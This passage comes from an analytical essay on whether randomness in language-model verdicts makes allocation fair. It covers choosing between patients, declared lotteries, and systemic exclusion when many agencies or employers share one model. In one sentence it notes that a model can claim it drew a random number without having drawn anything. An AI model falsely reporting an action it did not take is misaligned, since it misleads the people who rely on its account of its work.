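A model's explanation for its verdict is sometimes harmless. If the model chooses the same patient in 99 per cent of runs and usually gives the same reason, the result may well depend on that reason. The explanation becomes more of a problem as the odds approach even, which is also when a lottery would be most appropriate.

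The reasons models give also come from a narrow range. In Russo and colleagues' study, the ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6 per cent of their references to values, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' references and 5.5 per cent of people's. Models mentioned some values, including child welfare, less often than people did. The study covered everyday quarrels, but if the same is true of medical cases, a patient whose claim rests on an unusual consideration may not see it mentioned, whichever way the verdict goes.

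### Chance that nobody planned

Someone might reply that the doctor's intentions don't affect what the patients receive. Suppose two patients have equal claims and the model chooses each half the time. The doctor takes the first answer, thinking it a considered judgment. The losing patient had the same chance a coin toss would have given her. On Broome's account, that chance should count even though nobody intended it.

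Jain and colleagues reject a similar argument about human decision-makers. They object that human inconsistency can follow social biases, and that fair randomisation has to suit the problem and the data. For instance, someone must decide whether to include everyone in the draw or only those near the cutoff, and how steeply the odds should rise with the strength of a claim. Inconsistent people don't make these choices. The second objection also applies to the doctor's use of the model. Even if the model gave this pair of patients 50/50 odds, it may give 97/3 odds to the next pair when their claims are equally balanced.

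A model has one advantage over an inconsistent judge in that a hospital can measure the odds of each verdict. It could run the same case 1,000 times and find that the split is close to even. But a hospital that checks the odds, approves them and then relies on them has deliberately adopted a lottery. Until it does this, it has no grounds for telling patients their chances are equal.

Unplanned chance may therefore happen to be fair to a particular pair of patients, at least on Broome's account. It is a poor policy, because the hospital cannot know when this has happened. Stone would judge even those cases more harshly, since the doctor did nothing to keep bad reasons out and meant to follow whatever reasons the model gave.

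### Models that recommend a coin toss

A model can also recommend that the hospital draw lots, as in the earlier example of the shelter with one bed. The hospital can then discuss the recommendation before acting on it.

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models would do this by repeating their cases with a coin toss as a third option. The models seldom chose the coin, while people chose it across most of the cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less than people. The researchers suspected the wording might be the problem, so they replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models still rarely avoided a choice.

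They then fine-tuned four smaller open models, which means they trained them further on a limited set of examples, using answers from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The models trained on each person's first 30 answers and then predicted the other ten. With the coin as an option, the most successful model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 45 to 66 per cent correct. None of the four had chosen the coin before fine-tuning, and afterwards they chose it often. But in more than 60 per cent of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked a patient, and they failed to choose it in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

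Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't fully teach models when indecision is appropriate. This is open to doubt because the models received a description of the patients but not of the person whose answer they had to predict. Suppose that, for every pair of patients, a fifth of people would toss a coin. A model that had learned this perfectly would toss a coin in a fifth of its runs. Four fifths of those tosses would be for people who had made a choice, and the model would miss four fifths of the people who wanted a coin. A fairer test would compare the model's proportion of coin tosses with people's for each pair of patients.

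Even a model that passed this test would be an odd guide for a hospital. It would recommend a lottery in a fifth of runs and name a patient in the rest. An unannounced draw would then determine whether the weaker claimant got any chance.

Newer models gave very different answers in a later study by some of the same researchers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 19 configurations of 12 models on a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or use drugs but has stopped. Of the human participants, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to A, 3.2 per cent gave it to B and the rest chose to decide randomly. Most model configurations chose to decide randomly in nearly every run. Models that reasoned first gave the kidney to A 9.4 per cent of the time, and the others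 did so 24.7 per cent of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues found the same preference when they reworded the third option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the patients, who were now identical except for a behaviour that the models did not count against B. This is plausible, since the earlier patients differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age. But the models had also changed, so comparing the two main experiments can't show how much each change contributed.

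The models rated B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, but they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as much more unfair (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people). Hosseini and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. Where a model had rated B highly responsible and still chose a random draw, its reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced an answer. But most of these models gave the same answer nearly every time, so chance can't have decided it, and the stated reason is more believable than one given for a 50/50 verdict.

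A recommendation to draw lots can still be wrong if past behaviour weakens a claim to treatment. Most of the human participants apparently thought that it did, so on their view the models were giving equal chances to unequal claims. The recommendation also varied by treatment and by model. Claude Haiku without reasoning recommended drawing lots in every run for kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker 85 per cent of the time. Smoking made recovery from the hip replacement harder, which was a medical reason to prefer the non-smoker. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never recommended drawing lots.

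### Running a declared lottery

If the hospital agrees that it should draw lots, the simplest method is to toss a coin in front of witnesses. Jain and colleagues note that people have already used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments and medical school places. A model could still help when there are many patients with complicated records, provided the hospital keeps the assessment of claims separate from the draw.

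The hospital would first decide what counts towards a claim and who can enter the draw. It could ask the model to assess each patient in a separate conversation, so that nobody gains by coming first, and average several runs to reduce noise. Staff would have to check these assessments for the kind of bias described above, because running the draw fairly wouldn't correct biased odds.

Random variation in the scores does less damage if the hospital uses them as weights in a lottery than if it gives the kidney to the highest scorer. For example, two patients might have true average scores of 52 and 48, with the same 4-point noise as GPT-6 Luna's scores for job applicants. If the highest scorer gets the kidney, the second patient receives it in about 24 per cent of runs, and a small error in either score can change who gets it. In a weighted lottery, an error that reversed the two scores would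 change the second patient's chance only from 48 to 52 per cent.

Jain and colleagues also propose using disagreement between models to set the odds. They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, treating places on support programmes as the scarce good. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 ranked among the strongest claimants got a place. A lottery allocated the remaining places, weighting each person by the share of models that had selected them. With random forests, the lottery allocated about a third of the places, and the share of places going to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year fell by only 0.2 percentage points. It fell by 0.6 points when the same number of places were drawn among people near the cutoff.

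A hospital could copy this with a single language model by asking it to choose 100 times and using the shares as odds. If the model splits 65/35, the two patients have almost the same chances as they would from one sampled answer. But the hospital knows the odds before the draw and can correct them if they depend on the order of the names. It also has to defend them, which may be difficult because a 65/35 split measures how unsettled the model is and doesn't show that one claim is nearly twice as strong as the other. When doctors can't say how much stronger one claim is, equal odds are easier to justify.

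The draw needs a random source outside the model. The hospital could assign the numbers 00 to 64 to one patient and 65 to 99 to the other, write this down, and use two digits from a public lottery held that evening. Many models can also run a random number generator for the user, but the record of the draw should come from the generator, because a model can write that it drew 37 without having drawn anything.

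One draw should be final, and the hospital should decide in advance what would justify another, such as the winner becoming too ill for surgery. It should also record the patients' descriptions, the model and its settings, the odds, the time of the draw and the result. Some patients would still object to a decision by chance, as the surveys mentioned earlier suggest. But the hospital could tell the loser what her odds were, why it held a draw and how she can check the result, without claiming that she lost because of some fact about the other patient.

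## When one model decides for many people and many institutions

Suppose the landlord evicts his tenant and she applies to ten letting agencies that all screen applicants with the same language model. If the model misjudges her, it may make the same mistake at all ten. Creel and Hellman think an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody, but they see a moral problem here and propose a remedy that involves chance.

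### Refusal everywhere

If one employer rejects a job applicant for a silly reason, she can usually try another. Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring model whose training data included a few graduates of Williams College, all of whom happened to be terrible employees. The model might then reject every Williams graduate, which wouldn't serve the employer's aims. A good applicant from Williams loses one opportunity if one firm uses this model, but she may have nowhere left to apply if most of an industry uses it.

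Creel and Hellman hold that shutting someone out of an important part of life is a moral concern in itself, whether or not she belongs to a disadvantaged group. They don't defend this at length, but think many moral theories would support it. The exclusion is more serious when more institutions use the tool and when the good matters more. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) makes a similar point about bottlenecks, which form when repeated refusals close off many paths at once.

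Arbitrariness matters only indirectly in this argument. Exclusion on such a scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary tool can't provide one because it doesn't even serve the employers' aims. An accurate tool provides some, but Creel and Hellman think it may be too weak when the exclusion is severe. Their remedy therefore aims to stop the same person from being refused everywhere, rather than to remove every arbitrary feature.

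Breaking up a dominant supplier would help, but rival companies may train their models on the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found, in tests on standard fairness datasets, that shared training data reliably made outcomes more alike.

Creel and Hellman recommend that employers keep a set of comparably good classifiers and pick one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One classifier finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first classifier, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks between the two at random, Juan and Alice each have an even chance with each employer, and the chance that ten employers all miss Juan is about one in 1,000.

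They think adding randomness inside one model would also be better than a single fixed rule. But they prefer a set of classifiers, because then a good classifier has rated each selected applicant among the best, which is a reason in her favour. If a model adds noise to its scores, an applicant may get through only because of the noise.

Sampling from a language model adds randomness inside one model. The answer may still include a reason for choosing an applicant, but nobody has tested whether the runs that give this reason make good decisions overall, whereas a developer would test each classifier in the set.

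### Ten agencies and one applicant

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people whom every institution refuses. For n people and m institutions, it is:

SER = (1/n) Σ_i Π_j 1[o_ij = 0]

Here o_ij is 1 if institution j accepts person i and 0 if it refuses. The bracket equals 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, so the product is 1 only if all m institutions refuse that person.

Suppose the ten agencies send the model identical descriptions of the tenant and accept everyone it approves. If the model follows a fixed rule, she gets either ten acceptances or ten refusals. If each agency takes a fresh sample, and each sample approves her with probability p, all ten refuse her with probability (1 − p)¹⁰:

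| Chance of approval at each agency | Chance that all ten refuse | Applications needed for a 95% chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

If her chance of approval is 30 per cent each time, sampling almost guarantees her at least one approval, whereas a rule that always followed the likelier verdict would give her none.

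But suppose the model confuses her with a tenant who wrecked a flat, and gives her only a 2 per cent chance. This serious mistake will probably leave her without a flat, even with sampling. The person who did wreck the flat has the same 2 per cent chance, because the odds reflect the model's assessment, right or wrong. A random choice among classifiers would help her more if some of them didn't make this mistake. As the hospital simulation showed, though, some qualified people miss out under every available model.

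### When there are only so many places

The example assumes that the agencies have a flat for everyone the model approves. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that its conclusion depends largely on this assumption. If there are ten vacant flats and 100 applicants who want one each, 90 will go without, whether the agencies use one model or ten. An applicant refused by one agency may also still be accepted by the next, even if both rank applicants identically, because once the top applicant has taken a flat, the runner-up becomes the first choice for the next one.

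Random choice can still change which 90 people miss out. If the same people would otherwise miss out every year, that might be reason enough to use it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that using several different algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people will miss out. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its favourite, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again. A new random draw each year would give B a chance, but this supports a lottery rather than a variety of fixed rules.

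They also question whether giving more people a chance always makes an allocation fairer. Suppose two applicants' claims justify chances of 90 and 10 per cent. Giving the place to the stronger applicant comes closer to those odds than tossing a coin. This matters for sampled verdicts because, as the kidney cases showed, a model's odds may not match the strength of anyone's claims.

Interviews differ from jobs because one person can have several. Jain and colleagues' simulations allowed the same person to win a place at more than one institution. They gave 1,000 people claims between 0 and 1, most of them near the middle, and each institution had places for a quarter of the people. The institutions saw the claims with a small random error (standard deviation 0.025). When all of them took the highest scorers, they chose mostly the same people, so nearly three quarters got no place.

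The researchers then reserved some places for the strongest claimants and filled the rest by weighted lottery among people near the cutoff. They report that, with more than two institutions, this reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20 per cent and expected utility by about 2 per cent. Expected utility here is the average chance that a selected person turns out well, such as an interviewee getting the job.

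How far systemic exclusion falls depends on how many people enter the draw. Suppose each institution has places for a quarter of people. It gives half its places to the top eighth and draws the other half among the next quarter, who each have roughly an even chance. With three institutions, one in eight of the people in the draw will lose every time. The 62.5 per cent below them never enter, so systemic exclusion is about 66 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without a draw or any random error. That is a fall of about an eighth, so the larger reduction presumably requires a wider draw or more institutions.

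In the Swiss unemployment data described earlier, the draw covered people on whom 11 retrained models disagreed. Utility was the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year. With places for a quarter of the people, the results were:

| Type of model | Places settled by lot | People in the draw | Utility with strict ranking | Utility with the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
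| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

With random forests and decision trees, the draw reduced utility more when places were scarcer. When there were places for only a tenth of the people, the decision trees' predictions differed so much that the draw decided 97 per cent of places, and utility fell from 69.5 to 64.6 per cent. Drawing the same number of places among people near the cutoff would have lowered it by only 1.2 percentage points.

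Jain and colleagues also tried a lottery for people about whom a model has less evidence because they are unlike those in the training data. With random forests, a fifth of the people entered this lottery, but it filled only 1 per cent of the places. Each entrant's chance was about one in 80, which is little help to someone the model has misjudged.

### Whether the draws are independent

The figure of 2.8 per cent for ten refusals holds only if the ten draws are independent, and data from real hiring suggest that refusals cluster. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied more than three million people who applied for jobs through pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score applicants on how they play online games. The algorithms rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were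 rejected for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, only about one in 1,000 of these applicants would have been rejected every time, even with a rejection rate of 50 per cent.

Shared errors may not explain all of this difference. Someone who suits few jobs will get many rejections even from unrelated judges, just as a person with a 2 per cent chance at each agency usually fails at all ten. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms. Repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. But the researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, so differences in quality were less likely to cause repeated rejections.

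The researchers also had pymetrics evaluate a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Using different language models doesn't make the decisions independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tend to be correlated. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of invented job applicants, repeating each comparison 20 times at a temperature of 1. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the models chose her less than half the time. If each model had been equally likely to favour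 either applicant, independently of the others, this would have happened about 1 per cent of the time.

The actual exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent for base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 17.3 per cent for the same models after further training had turned them into assistants. The assistant models agreed with one another more often, partly because they gave more weight to qualifications. But most of them also became less likely to choose older applicants, whose exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

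This measure describes what would happen if each employer sampled repeatedly and followed the majority. An applicant whom each of the ten models chooses 40 per cent of the time counts as excluded. Yet if each employer took only one sample, and the samples were independent, all ten would reject her just 0.6 per cent of the time. Majority voting can therefore turn a moderate disadvantage at each employer into rejection by all of them. Single samples help an applicant much less if each model chooses her only 5 per cent of the time, since she still has a 60 per cent chance of being rejected by all ten.

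The ten agencies that share one model also get independent draws only if the software generates a new answer each time. If the supplier stores the first answer and returns it whenever another agency sends the same text, one draw decides all ten applications. The tenant with a 30 per cent chance of approval then has a 70 per cent risk of refusal everywhere, compared with 2.8 per cent if the draws were independent. This drawback has to be weighed against the advantage of storing answers discussed earlier, which is that people in identical positions get identical verdicts.

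### From jobs and loans to moral verdicts

Favourable moral verdicts, unlike jobs, are not in limited supply. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their reply fails in such cases, and give film awards as an example. Every awards committee can choose the same actor, so if all the committees rank actors with one algorithm, fewer actors will win anything.

The same could happen with blame. Suppose a man has lied to ten friends, and each of them asks the same chatbot, in the same words, whether it would be acceptable to end the friendship. If the model always answers "yes", he may lose all ten. If each friend instead gets a fresh sample with a 70 per cent chance of "yes", and acts on it, the chance that he loses every friend is again 2.8 per cent.

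It is less clear that he has any claim to this protection. If ending the friendship is the right response, the friends who stay have made a mistake, even if he welcomes it. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that if one actor really was the best, perhaps he should win all the awards. If the man deserves forgiveness, sampling saves him from complete isolation, but he still loses seven friends on average, when he would lose none with a model that gave the right answer.

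Creel and Hellman's argument concerns one person who meets the same decision many times, and many moral verdicts aren't like that. Suppose 1,000 landlords, each with a tenant in the same position, ask whether eviction is acceptable. The model splits 70/30, and its likelier verdict has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The number of landlords who get the wrong answer would be:

| | If the likelier verdict is right | If the likelier verdict is wrong | On average |
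|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the likelier verdict | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Everyone gets a fresh sample | About 300 | About 700 | 420 |

As in the earlier calculation, sampling adds 120 wrong answers on average, but here it also removes the risk that all 1,000 landlords are wrong together. The extra mistakes could be worth accepting if harm grew faster than the number of mistakes. For example, a thousand evictions in one town could fill its shelters, leaving the last families with nowhere to go. Similarly, a person refused by all ten agencies loses her last chance with the tenth refusal. But if the 1,000 tenants live far apart, each loses one home, and none of them benefits from other landlords making different mistakes.

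A model can give different verdicts on a contested question without making an error, if either answer is defensible. If it always gives the same answer, one side of the dispute becomes the standard advice for everyone who uses the model. Sampling answers at random preserves some variety, but it gives people in identical positions opposite advice. A company could avoid both problems by having the model give everyone the same account of the disagreement.

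Variety may also help people learn, which Hedden and Raghavan think is perhaps the best objection to relying on one algorithm. If everyone always picks the option that has done best so far, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another trial. In their simulations, groups that learned separately produced better evidence about which of two options was superior than one group that shared all its experience did. They add that even a little randomness can provide enough exploration. If some landlords evict and others wait, somebody could find out how often tenants catch up with their rent. But someone has to collect the results, and they would show only what each choice leads to, not how much weight a tenant's home deserves.

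### Spreading errors and reducing them

One objection is that the tenant wants the model to judge her correctly, not to misjudge someone else in her place. Creel and Hellman don't defend bad selection tools, and they expect employers to keep improving theirs. They claim that any remaining errors do less harm when they are spread around. They also think misclassified people would be hard to find, because an algorithm that could identify them wouldn't have misclassified them.

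Variety can reduce errors as well as spread them out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when institutions share an algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the one each would have used alone. Independent assessments can together draw on more information, and a second firm may notice a good candidate the first overlooked.

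Combining the assessments can be better still. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose quality the firms could only estimate. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate, but firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. Hedden and Raghavan admit that averaging may be impractical, since someone would have to collect and combine every firm's information. The average can also be wrong about a candidate, and every firm would then make the same mistake about her.

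Sampling one model gives the agencies different answers without the new information that made the separate estimates useful. Ten samples differ because the software drew different random numbers, not because anyone learned more about the tenant, for example by calling the previous landlord.

The tenant whom the model confuses with someone else would benefit more from an independent review than from further samples. If each sample has a 2 per cent chance of approving her, ten samples give her only an 18 per cent chance of at least one approval. A single reviewer who checked her file would improve on that with even a 30 per cent chance of noticing the confusion and approving her.
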